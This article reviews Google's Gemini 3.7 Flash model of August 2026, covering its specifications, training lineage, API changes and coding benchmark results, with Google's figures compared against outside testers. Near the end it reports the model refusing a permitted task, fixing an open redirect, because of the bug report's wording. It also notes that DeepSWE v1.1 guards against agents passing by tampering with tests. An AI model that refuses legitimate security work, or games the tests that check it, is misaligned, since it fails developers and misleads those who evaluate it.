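# Gemini 3.7 Flash: Google's August 2026 model for coding and AI agents

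## What Google released on August 13, 2026

Gemini 3.7 Flash is a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to read and write language and computer code. Google released it on August 13, 2026, according to Google Cloud's product page, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. It accepts text, images, audio and video and replies in text. Google sells it mainly for writing software and running AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. It came out 23 days after the previous model in the line, Gemini 3.6 Flash. As of December 2026, Google has moved on to Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 series, so the scores and rival models from the launch reflect the market in August.

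Most people who use Google's products could not select the new model on launch day. Developers got it through the Gemini API, which lets other programs send requests to the model, and through programming tools such as Google Antigravity. Businesses got it through the Gemini Enterprise products. 9to5Google reported in *Gemini 3.7 Flash launches three weeks after last model, live in Spark* that the only part of the Gemini app to get the model was Gemini Spark, a personal agent for Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. (The "Pro" in the subscription name does not refer to the Pro models below.) Google had offered 3.6 Flash to everyone in the app.

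### Tokens, agents, thinking levels and benchmarks

A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes, often a piece of a word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters to a token, and 60 to 80 English words to 100 tokens. By that rule, a single request to Gemini 3.7 Flash can hold roughly 630,000 to 840,000 words (1,048,576 tokens), and a reply can run to roughly 40,000 to 50,000 words (65,536 tokens). Sound and pictures also use tokens, and Google Cloud caps a request at about 8.4 hours of audio or 45 minutes of video with sound. Google bills by the token, and for this model it charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

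An agent is a model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands). TechRadar's *Claude Sonnet 5 is here* described such models as able to plan, use tools and work with less step-by-step input from the user. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, for example, the model might read the bug report and request a file. The software around the model opens the file and returns its contents. The model then writes a change and requests a test run. If tests fail, the software sends back the error messages and the model tries again. This can go on for dozens of rounds. The Gemini API keeps no memory between requests, according to Google's developer guide to thinking, so the software has to resend the record of the work with each one. A long task therefore uses many tokens, and an early mistake can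 waste all the work that follows.

Gemini models also write out reasoning before they answer. The user sees at most a summary of this reasoning but pays for all of it, at the output rate. The thinking level controls how much reasoning the model writes. Gemini 3.7 Flash has three levels: low, which reduces delay and cost; medium, the default; and high, at which the first word of the answer may take much longer to appear. (Gemini 3.1 Pro defaults to high.) 3.6 Flash had a fourth level, minimal, which for most requests amounted to no reasoning. Requesting minimal on 3.7 Flash returns an error, according to Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Two testers who run the same model at different levels can get different scores and different bills, so the model's name alone is a poor guide to its quality or cost.

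FrontierCode 1.1 Main, one of the benchmarks in Google's announcement, tests models on 100 programming tasks in several languages. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash for coding, AI agent projects* (2026), code must work, go through bug testing and follow the project's style guide to do well. Google reported a score of 43.6% for 3.7 Flash, compared with 34.4% for 3.6 Flash. That is a big improvement in three weeks, but the new model still scored below 50% on the kind of code a company would put into use.

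Some benchmarks have no answer key, so judges compare the work of two models on the same task. The results of many such comparisons go into an Elo score, a rating that comes from chess. Only the gap between two scores matters. On the usual scale, a model 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

Developers have reasons to make their own models look good, and the crudest way to do it is to train a model on the test questions. Fortune (2026) recalled that Meta was accused of manipulating test results for an earlier model, and that one of its AI executives flatly denied training on test sets. The launch coverage reports no such accusation against Google over 3.7 Flash, but the risk is a good reason to give more weight to results from testers outside Google.

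### Flash and Pro

Google sells Gemini in tiers. Pro models are larger and more capable, while Flash models are faster and cheaper. Flash-Lite, the tier below Flash, is faster and cheaper still, so SiliconANGLE's description of 3.7 Flash as "entry-level" places it one tier too low. Models from different tiers can also work together. In one Google demonstration, 3.6 Flash coordinates the work while 3.5 Flash-Lite generates 25 web designs.

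Buyers who choose Flash mostly give up strength on the hardest problems. When Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models' for coding* (2026) described it as offering better speed at a lower price, but weaker results than the planned 3.5 Pro on tasks that need deep reasoning. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* makes a similar distinction, listing agents, coding and video as the main uses of 3.7 Flash and "deep reasoning, high-complexity tasks" for 3.1 Pro.

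This ranking holds within a generation but not always across generations. By Google's own figures, 3.5 Flash had already beaten the older 3.1 Pro on several tests of coding and agent work. Google Cloud describes 3.7 Flash's abilities as an agent inconsistently, as "near-Pro" in the developer's guide and "Pro-level" on the product page. The guide compares it with 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) presented in February as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. (A model card is the document in which a developer sets out a model's specifications, test results, limits and safety findings.) By August, 3.1 Pro was six months old, which made it a fairly modest standard for comparison.

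### Three Flash models between May and August

The sequence began on May 19, 2026, at I/O, Google's annual conference for developers. There Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and made it the default model both in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. In Google's *Gemini 3.5*, the company promised intelligence to rival large flagship models at the speed of the Flash series, and said it looked forward to rolling out 3.5 Pro the following month. It also presented Gemini Spark, which ran on 3.5 Flash. (SiliconANGLE dates Spark's debut to March, but Google itself places the launch at I/O.)

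Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash nine weeks later, on July 21, together with 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security holes. Only governments and trusted partners would get access to Flash Cyber. In *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Google stressed that 3.6 Flash used 17% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash on one set of tests, took fewer reasoning steps and cost less per token. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) connected this emphasis on lower costs with businesses' efforts to control their AI spending. Google was still testing 3.5 Pro with partners.

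Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13. The gap between releases had shrunk from 63 days to 23, but Google had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro.

### What "workhorse" means

Tulsee Doshi, a senior director of product management at Google, wrote the launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*. She called the model Google's "most intelligent workhorse model yet for coding and agents". She promised substantial improvements in software engineering, knowledge work (roughly, office work with documents and data) and web development, at an introductory price per token that was half of 3.6 Flash's original price. Google repeated these claims nearly word for word on September 1, in *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026).

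Google uses "workhorse" for the model a company calls thousands of times a day for routine work, rather than the one it saves for its hardest problems. Google had used the same word for 3.6 Flash three weeks before. Thurrott's *Google Launches Gemini 3.7 Flash Model* described the Flash family similarly, as lightweight models for high-volume tasks and for agents that run in large numbers. So "most intelligent workhorse yet" compares 3.7 Flash with earlier Flash models. Doshi did not claim that it was the best model on the market or the best that Google could make.

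Some of the customers Google named when it launched 3.5 Flash were using it for routine but intricate work. The finance company Ramp used it to help read complex invoices, and the accounting firm Xero was deploying agents to identify suppliers and gather the details for American tax forms. These jobs don't require brilliant ideas, but they have many steps and recur often, so speed, price and a low error rate matter most.

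Doshi also made claims about the model's behavior in use that are harder to verify. Compared with 3.6 Flash, she wrote, it adapts better to roadblocks, asks for clarification when it needs to and follows instructions more faithfully, so engineers have less to supervise and fewer attempts to repeat. She added that it puts more effort into planning and tool calls, whereas in July the selling point was fewer reasoning steps and fewer tool calls. The extra effort presumably uses more tokens, which customers pay for.

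### The rivals in Google's comparison

Google set 3.7 Flash beside its predecessor and three models from other companies:

- Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic, is the middle model of the Claude range; Anthropic describes its performance as close to that of the larger Claude Opus 4.8, at lower prices.
- GPT-5.6 Terra, from OpenAI, is "a balanced model for everyday work", in the words of OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and stands between the flagship Sol and the cheap, fast Luna.
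- Muse Spark 1.2, from Meta, is a model with a focus on coding that came out on August 5, eight days before 3.7 Flash, as van Weelie (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, reported.

These were the natural competitors for a workhorse model in August 2026, but they were not the strongest models available. Anthropic stated in the *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 that the model did not advance the company's frontier beyond its Opus and Mythos models, and OpenAI's flagship was Sol. A week before Google's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first on its overall index. OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* listed Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 as the frontier at the time, with Meta's model narrowly behind. Google did not include any of those four in its comparison.

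Comparing the model with mid-priced ones seems fair for a buyer who wants a cheap, capable model and won't pay for Opus 5. The comparison is weaker support for "Frontier intelligence with action", the slogan on the model line-up page of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* said on launch day that Google was still trailing Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier. A comparison with mid-priced models can't show that Google has caught up.

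The comparison with Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 is also limited. The results table in the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), covers eighteen benchmarks but has figures for Muse Spark 1.2 on only six, so Google mostly compared its model with Sonnet 5 and Terra. SiliconANGLE reported that 3.7 Flash beat both on nine of the eighteen.

### The claims to check

Leaving aside the adjectives, Google made six claims at the launch that outside measurements or later events can bear out or contradict:

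1. Three weeks of work, drawing on developers' feedback and "algorithmic innovations", produced a substantially better model than 3.6 Flash.
2. The new model is better at finding and fixing bugs, more often writes correct code at the first attempt, and builds more complete web applications from fewer prompts.
3. It reasons more accurately in fields such as finance, law and the biosciences, and completes more of the multi-step jobs that businesses want to automate.
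4. It costs half the original price of 3.6 Flash per token, which together with the better performance makes agents economical to run in large numbers.
5. It makes Gemini Spark more efficient and more accurate, especially when Spark works with Google's own office applications.
6. It comes with updated safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while leaving beneficial uses open.

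## What changed in the model in three weeks

Google has disclosed little about how it turned 3.6 Flash into 3.7 Flash. In the launch post, Google said only that it looked forward to bringing the "algorithmic innovations" behind the model to future ones. In the model card, Google DeepMind states that the model is "based on Gemini 3.6 Flash" and credits "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". These phrases are broad enough to cover a new way of scoring answers during training, a new way of generating practice problems, or much else. For architecture, training data, hardware and software, Google DeepMind refers readers to the 3.6 Flash model card.

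### Following the model cards back

Google DeepMind's older cards do the same. For those four topics, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the card for 3.5 Flash, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) names the hardware and software but refers readers to Gemini 3 Pro for architecture and data. A reader has to open five documents to find out what kind of network 3.7 Flash is.

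| Model | Card published | Based on | Knowledge cutoff in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No earlier model | January 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | See Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | See Gemini 3 Flash |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains |

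(The chain has grown since. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), that model is based on 3.7 Flash, and its card points back to the 3.7 card for the architecture.)

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, with a "sparse mixture-of-experts" design. Such a network contains many smaller parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can be very large without a matching rise in the computation needed for each token. None of the five cards gives the number of experts or the overall size of the model, so they don't show how much smaller a Flash model is than a Pro model.

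Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on web documents, code, images, audio and video. The material came from public datasets, web crawlers, licensing deals, Google's business and staff, users of Google's products (subject to its terms and their settings) and other AI models. Google removed duplicates and filtered out low-quality and harmful content. It trained the model on TPUs, its own AI chips, using JAX and ML Pathways software.

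Part of this description must be out of date for 3.7 Flash, because the card dates from November 2025 and the model has some knowledge of the world up to March 2026. Google must have added newer training material at some point, but the cards don't give its source or amount.

The words "based on" are also vague. They could mean that Google took a finished model and trained it further, which is plausible for two Flash models released three weeks apart. But Google also uses them to relate Gemini 3 Flash to the larger Gemini 3 Pro, where that reading fits less well. In a May 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Model Eats the Scaffolding*, Tulsee Doshi said that Google uses distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) to reduce the size of its models, so Pro influences Flash and Flash influences Flash-Lite. She added that Google also scales up the recipe for a Flash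 model to make a Pro model.

### Pretraining and later training

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of material. It picks up most of its knowledge of language and the world this way, and the process typically takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. In the second stage, usually called post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and solve problems. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind lists three kinds of post-training data: examples of instructions, people's preferences between answers, and data for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. For a coding agent, a good result might be a program that passes its tests.

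Commentators have inferred that Google changed only the post-training between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. The model cards fit that view, since the two models have the same token limits and latest knowledge cutoff, and Google lists no new architecture, data or hardware. The improvements Google stresses, such as more careful planning and better handling of obstacles, are also in the kind of behavior that post-training shapes.

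Post-training alone has produced a large gain before. TBPN Digest's *Google's Logan Kilpatrick on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro on some tests, including the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, because it had a month of post-training improvements that Pro lacked at launch. Kilpatrick works at Google DeepMind, so this is an insider's explanation, though the digest only summarizes an interview. If a month of post-training could lift a small model above a larger one, a substantial improvement between two Flash releases is not surprising.

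Still, this is an inference, as Google has not described its method. The 23 days between releases also don't show how fast Google can improve a model, because it could have started work on 3.7 Flash well before it released 3.6 Flash.

### Inputs, outputs and knowledge

The new training did not change the model's limits of about a million input tokens and 65,000 output tokens, which are the same as those of 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's developer page lists PDF files among the accepted inputs. Developers can connect the model to Google Search and Google Maps, let it run code, or have it operate a computer (a feature still in preview). It doesn't work with the Live API, Google's interface for real-time conversation. It also can't generate images or sound, so for one launch demonstration, a 3D game, Google paired it with Nano Banana, an image model, to make the characters and textures.

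A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. Until this summer, the cutoff for Google's models was unusually old. When the interviewer on Cognitive Revolution asked in May why the public Gemini models still had a January 2025 cutoff, Kilpatrick replied, "Can I categorize this as a bug?" Doshi said an update was on Google's radar but stressed that the models can search the web for anything recent.

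The knowledge cutoff moved to March 2026 with 3.6 Flash, according to that model's card. Version 3.7 has the same cutoff, with a warning that its knowledge may end in January 2025 in some domains. Google DeepMind does not list those domains. The gaps would make sense if Google had added newer material to an older base model instead of pretraining a new one, though that is a guess. A programmer may find that the model knows the current version of one software library but only an early 2025 version of another. It's safer to give the model current documentation or turn on search than to rely on the March date.

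### Choosing a thinking level

Developers set the thinking level separately for each request. The default has been medium since 3.5 Flash, down from high in Gemini 3 Flash, as a table in Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash 最新消息* shows. A developer who moves a program from Gemini 3 Flash without choosing a level will therefore get medium instead of high. Programs that set a numerical "thinking budget" also need updating, because the new models take a named level instead.

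The next model has the same three levels, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* explains when to use each. It recommends low for work where delay matters most, such as live chat or responding to a system failure. Medium is for most tasks, including complex code and agents, and high is for mathematics, deep reasoning and difficult jobs with many steps. For video, Google Cloud suggests low for searching a transcript, medium for summarizing a lecture, and high for spotting split-second movements or reasoning across more than an hour of footage.

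The loss of the minimal setting matters most for programs that sort or extract data from huge numbers of short texts, where reasoning adds cost and delay for little benefit. EvoLink, a service that gives developers access to AI models, suggests trying Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for such work. EvoLink also automatically changes requests for minimal to low so that its customers' programs don't receive an error.

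### What breaks when a developer switches

In principle, a developer switches models by changing one name in a program. In practice, Google Cloud lists several common habits that no longer work:

- Setting the temperature. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the settings called temperature, top_p and top_k control how often it picks a less likely one. Developers often set a low temperature to get more consistent answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash ignores all three settings without returning an error, so a developer may not notice that they have stopped working.
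- Penalizing repetition or asking for several answers at once. The settings frequency_penalty, presence_penalty and candidate_count do produce an error, and developers have to remove them.
- Being careless with the results of tool calls. When the model requests a tool, it sends a function call with a name and an identifier. The software must send back a response with the same name and identifier, and the number of responses must match the number of calls. If the model asks for three files, for example, an agent can't return just the two that it found; it needs a third response to report the failure.
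- Starting the model's answer for it. Some developers used to end a request with the first few characters of the reply, such as an opening bracket, to push the model into a certain format. Gemini 3.7 Flash does not support these "prefilled" turns, and the conversation history can't end with a turn by the model.

For more predictable output, Google Cloud recommends choosing a thinking level and supplying a schema, a template that the answer has to fit. A schema is a good replacement for the opening bracket but a weaker one for a low temperature, because it fixes the form of an answer and leaves most of the content free to vary.

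The model can also produce a malformed tool call when it writes a comment just before the call. Google Cloud's workaround is to keep this text away from the real tool calls by giving the model a dedicated function for such notes, with fields for the previous step, the plan and the next step.

Most of these rules predate 3.7 Flash. Google Cloud presents them as conventions of the whole Gemini 3 family, and Google had already told developers in its July guide to remove the sampling settings and prefilled turns for 3.6 Flash. Teams that followed that advice had little left to fix in August apart from any use of `minimal`, while teams coming from 3.5 Flash or earlier had more to change.

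### Agentic video understanding

Google DeepMind has revised the 3.7 Flash card since the launch. The mid-August version listed agents, coding and business workflows as uses for the model. By early September, Google DeepMind had added "support for agentic video understanding" to the description and complex video reasoning to the list of uses. The card was still dated August 2026, and the scores in its results table had not changed.

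Google released agentic video understanding on September 1 for 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (Rohan Doshi and Mario Lučić, 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*). The last two models date from July, so the feature can't be evidence of what Google improved between 3.6 and 3.7.

By default, Gemini processes video in what Google calls static mode, which takes one frame per second and places all the frames in the model's input at once. A 40-minute lecture becomes 2,400 frames, even if the question concerns a single slide, and anything that happens between two frames is lost. Developers can raise the frame rate, but this uses more tokens.

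In agentic mode, the model gets the video piece by piece. It can request part of the transcript, the sound or the picture, and it can choose a higher frame rate for a moment that needs a closer look. In an example from Google's documentation, the model checks a lecture's transcript for the main topics, loads some frames to verify the slides, and then answers. The developer turns this on with one setting and can see in the response when the model loaded each piece. Google charges the normal price per token, with no extra fee.

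Doshi and Lučić reported that agentic mode used up to 88% fewer tokens, cost up to 66% less and improved accuracy by up to 7%. These are the best results from a set of tests, and they don't all come from the same test. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) gives the details behind the token figure. On one test with long videos, the average query fell from 397,600 tokens to 47,700, while accuracy rose only slightly, from 87.5% to 88.5%. That is an excellent trade for anyone who analyzes long recordings, since they get about the same accuracy with roughly an eighth of the tokens.

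The savings depend on having a lot of video to skip. Google still recommends static mode for clips under five minutes when a quick answer matters, and for tasks that need precision throughout a clip. Agentic mode can run long enough on lengthy videos for the connection to time out, so Google advises developers to stream the response or run the request in the background.

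## Coding: what the benchmarks and hands-on tests showed

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than 3.6 Flash on all four coding benchmarks that Google featured at the launch. Among the rivals Google chose, it came first on two of them and second to GPT-5.6 Terra on the other two. Outside testers also found it better than 3.6 Flash, though one measured only half the gain that Google reported on the same benchmark. Google DeepMind's model card gives these scores:

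| Benchmark | 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 43.6% | 34.4% | 42.7% | 41.3% | no figure |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.3% | 48.6% | 53.8% | 69.6% | 54.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.8% | 78.0% | 80.4% | 87.4% | 82.9% |
| Code Arena, web development (Elo) | 1588 | 1538 | 1541 | 1523 | 1535 |

### FrontierCode: would a maintainer accept the code?

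Most coding benchmarks only check whether a program works. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to check whether the code is also good enough to keep. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that more than 20 open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The model gets a short description of the job and the project's guidelines, and has to work out the rest from the existing code.

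The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which means a maintainer would reject any change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score that also counts style and readability. Ordinary tests check most of the behavior, and a language model judges qualities that tests can't measure. The graders also check that the tested model's own tests fail on the original, faulty code, since a test that passes there hasn't caught the fault.

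In one task, the model has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly to the error stream. The code worked, and the user saw the same text. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus scored zero.

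FrontierCode 1.1 Main consists of the 100 hardest of the benchmark's 150 tasks. Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning level and reports the average score at the model's best level. A developer who leaves 3.7 Flash on its default level may therefore get weaker results than the published score suggests. Models also run in different harnesses, the software that carries out a model's tool calls and returns the results, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Version 1.1 allows ordinary internet use but scores a run zero if the model looks up the solution.

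The 43.6% score is an average grade, not the share of tasks that 3.7 Flash solved. At least 43.6% of its solutions must have cleared every blocker, because a solution that fails any blocker scores zero and no solution can score more than 100%. Google didn't publish the exact share.

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 9.2 points higher than 3.6 Flash, a substantial gain, but its lead over the rivals was small. Each of the 100 tasks is worth one point, so 3.7 Flash beat Sonnet 5 by less than one task. It was effectively level with Sonnet 5 and perhaps slightly ahead of Terra.

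### DeepSWE: larger jobs in unfamiliar projects

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, tests bigger pieces of work. Datacurve says its reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with about 120 for the changes in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular older benchmark. Its staff wrote 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages, according to Epoch AI. They never submitted the solutions to those projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The agent works without internet access, and a hand-written program then checks how the changed software behaves, so the model can solve the problem in its own way.

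The score is the share of attempts that pass across four runs of the whole set. Attempts that run out of time or exceed the model's input limit count as failures. Unlike FrontierCode, the official leaderboard runs every model in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, which makes the models easier to compare.

In DeepSWE version 1.1, Datacurve started copying the agent's finished code into a clean environment before testing it, so that an agent can't pass by tampering with the test software. It also repaired some unreliable tests. Most scores moved by only a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, the largest change for any model in the comparison (DeepSWE release notes, 2026). A DeepSWE score without a version number is therefore hard to interpret, especially for a Gemini model.

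The rise from 48.6% to 65.3%, or about 19 more tasks out of 113, is the strongest evidence for Google's claim of better coding. The margins of error on Datacurve's June leaderboard ranged from 1 to 6 points, so a gain of nearly 17 points is very unlikely to be chance. Terra's 4.3-point lead over 3.7 Flash is less certain.

Google's choice of rivals made the result look a little better than it was. In July, Google DeepMind compared 3.6 Flash with GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheap, fast model, and reported a score of 67% for Luna on DeepSWE v1.1. That was higher than 3.7 Flash's score three weeks later, when Google's table included Terra instead of Luna. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored just 12% in the July table. The new Flash model scored more than five times as high, so Google Cloud's description of it as "near-Pro" understates its performance on this kind of work.

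Google also promised "higher first-pass code accuracy", meaning that more of the code is right the first time. DeepSWE doesn't measure this directly, because the agent's one attempt at each task can include many rounds of testing and correction. In June, 3.5 Flash averaged 86 steps per task. A model could improve its score by writing better first drafts or by getting better at fixing bad ones.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1: work at the command line

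Terminal-Bench is an open-source benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. The tasks range from system administration to training small AI models. In an example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the agent has to train a program to predict the ratings of Yelp reviews. The program's file must be smaller than 150 megabytes, and its predictions must reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent hasn't seen. The agent gets credit only if it passes every test for the task.

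Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. According to the release notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026), some tasks depended on outside software that had since changed, and others allowed too little time or computing power for a valid solution. In one task, the instructions specified code in one database language, but the tests required another.

The harness can greatly affect the score. *Benchmarks as Software*, a paper on the revision, reports that switching from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered one OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. More time per task closed the gap, so the model could solve those tasks but had run out of time. Time limits should help a fast model like 3.7 Flash, which Artificial Analysis measured at about 340 output tokens per second, nearly three times Terra's speed. Some of its success on Terminal-Bench may come from fitting more work into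 the time allowed.

Vals AI, which tests models independently, ran all of Google's chosen rivals on Terminus 2. Its scores are lower than Google's for every model:

| Model | Google's figure | Vals AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7% (July) | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.4% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.4% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78.0% | 73.8% |
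| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 69.7% |

Google may not have tested the rival models itself. According to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methodology document for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the company ran Terminal-Bench on its own models and took other models' scores from the public leaderboard. For the other benchmarks, it used a mix of public leaderboards, its own runs and rival developers' reported figures. If Google did much the same in August, its table combines results from several testers with different equipment and settings. Vals AI's figures are better for comparing the models because a single tester produced them all with the same harness.

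On those figures, 3.7 Flash tied with Terra, beat Sonnet 5 by three points and finished slightly behind Luna. It solved 69 of the 89 tasks on average, compared with just under 66 for 3.6 Flash, a gain of 3.7 points and about half the 7.8 in Google's table. Gemini 3.5 Flash had solved 66, so in Vals AI's tests 3.6 Flash brought no improvement in July, and 3.7 Flash brought a small one.

Artificial Analysis, which tested 3.7 Flash before its release, found an 8-point gain over 3.6 Flash, very close to the gain Google reported. The two outside testers agree that the model improved but disagree about how much. Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard lists margins of error of roughly 2.4 to 2.9 points for a single model, and the margin for the difference between two models is larger. The real gain could plausibly be about 4 to 8 points.

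### Code Arena: which website do people prefer?

In Code Arena, a user asks for a website, two anonymous models each build one, and the user votes for the better result. Arena, the company that runs it, turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the wins and losses. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that 3.7 Flash joined the leaderboard on launch day, at the high thinking level.

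The launch post cites a rating of 1588 for 3.7 Flash and 1538 for 3.6 Flash. On the usual Elo scale, the expected win rate of the higher-rated model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 50 points, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to the power of −0.125 is about 0.75, and 1 divided by 1.75 is about 0.57. Users should therefore prefer the new model's website in about 57 of 100 comparisons. That is a real improvement, but someone who tried both models once could easily prefer the old one.

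Ties make the difference even less noticeable. LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, a 2025 post on an earlier version of the test, reported that 26% of votes were ties. If ties were still that common, and each counted as half a win, a model with a 50-point lead would win about 44 of 100 comparisons, tie 26 and lose 30.

The rating held steady after the early votes, which can be misleading. In early September, after about 3,000 votes, Tabbit, a site that collected the results, recorded a rating of 1587, plus or minus 12 points. The model then ranked 17th of 126. It led the rivals in Google's table by about as much as it led 3.6 Flash, with expected win rates of 57% against Sonnet 5 and 59% against Terra.

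Web development is the only area of coding where 3.7 Flash was clearly ahead of all three rivals. But voters judge what they see and click on, and a page can look excellent and still contain code that a FrontierCode maintainer would reject. The ratings also don't test Google's claim that the model needs fewer prompts to build a complete application.

### Google's conflicting figures

Google published three sets of coding scores for the launch, and they don't match. Most of the differences are small, but one considerably changes the size of the improvement.

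| Result | Model card | Launch post | Google Cloud guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 3.7 Flash | 65.3% | 65.3% | 63.7% |
| DeepSWE, 3.6 Flash | 48.6% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 3.7 Flash | 85.8% | no figure | 85.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 3.6 Flash | 78.0% | no figure | 73.0% |
| Code Arena, 3.7 Flash | 1588 | 1588 | 1592 |
| Code Arena, 3.6 Flash | 1538 | 1538 | 1532 |

Rounding probably explains why 3.6 Flash has two DeepSWE scores, 48.6% and 49.0%. Google's July table gave the score as 49%, and LLM Reference notes that Datacurve's leaderboard shows whole percentages. The exact score of 48.6% rounds to 49%, which someone at Google could then have written as 49.0%. Google hasn't confirmed this, but the discrepancy is harmless.

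The Code Arena figures may differ because they come from different days, and ratings shift as votes arrive. A gap of 60 points instead of 50 would raise the expected win rate from 57% to just under 59%.

The other differences are unexplained. Google Cloud doesn't say how it obtained the figures in its guide or give a version number for DeepSWE. The lower score of 63.7% could come from a separate run or a different setting.

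The gain on Terminal-Bench is 12.1 points in the guide and 7.8 in the model card. The guide's gain is larger only because its score for 3.6 Flash is five points lower than the card's; its score for 3.7 Flash is slightly lower too. The guide's 73.0% for 3.6 Flash is plausible, since Vals AI (2026) got 73.8% over three full trials at high effort. But Vals AI's score for 3.7 Flash is far below the guide's 85.1%. Google Cloud may have combined an old score from a stricter setup with a new score from a more generous one, which would exaggerate the progress. The 7.8-point gain is the safer of Google's two figures, because Artificial Analysis found almost the same improvement.

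### A test on a Rails application

Four days after the launch, the website of Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building web applications, published an independent test of coding agents. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 12 models three attempts at each of 21 tasks on one application and checked the results with hidden tests. Every model ran at its developer's default effort level, which is medium for 3.7 Flash. The test therefore complements the benchmarks above, where testers often choose the highest or best-performing level.

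Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 45 of its 63 runs, or 71%, and came tenth. Claude Opus 5 led with 92%. Of the models Google had used for comparison in July or August, Muse Spark 1.2 reached 76% and GPT-5.6 Luna 73%. The testers called Google's result "the definition of mid-tier". They didn't include 3.6 Flash, Sonnet 5 or Terra, so the test can't show whether the new model improved or how it compares with its closest competitors.

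In one of the failures, the model refused a task because of the wording of the bug report. The task was to fix an open redirect, a security flaw that lets an attacker use a trusted site's links to send visitors somewhere else. Such a refusal would frustrate a developer trying to make an application safer.

Kryukov and Petrov also studied how the models approached their tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash made the smallest changes for a given task and spent the longest checking its work after the last edit. It wrote no comments in the application code but 112 lines of them in tests. The long checking fits Google's description of a more diligent model, but none of the habits the testers measured predicted success. A team might still like the small changes because they are quicker to review.

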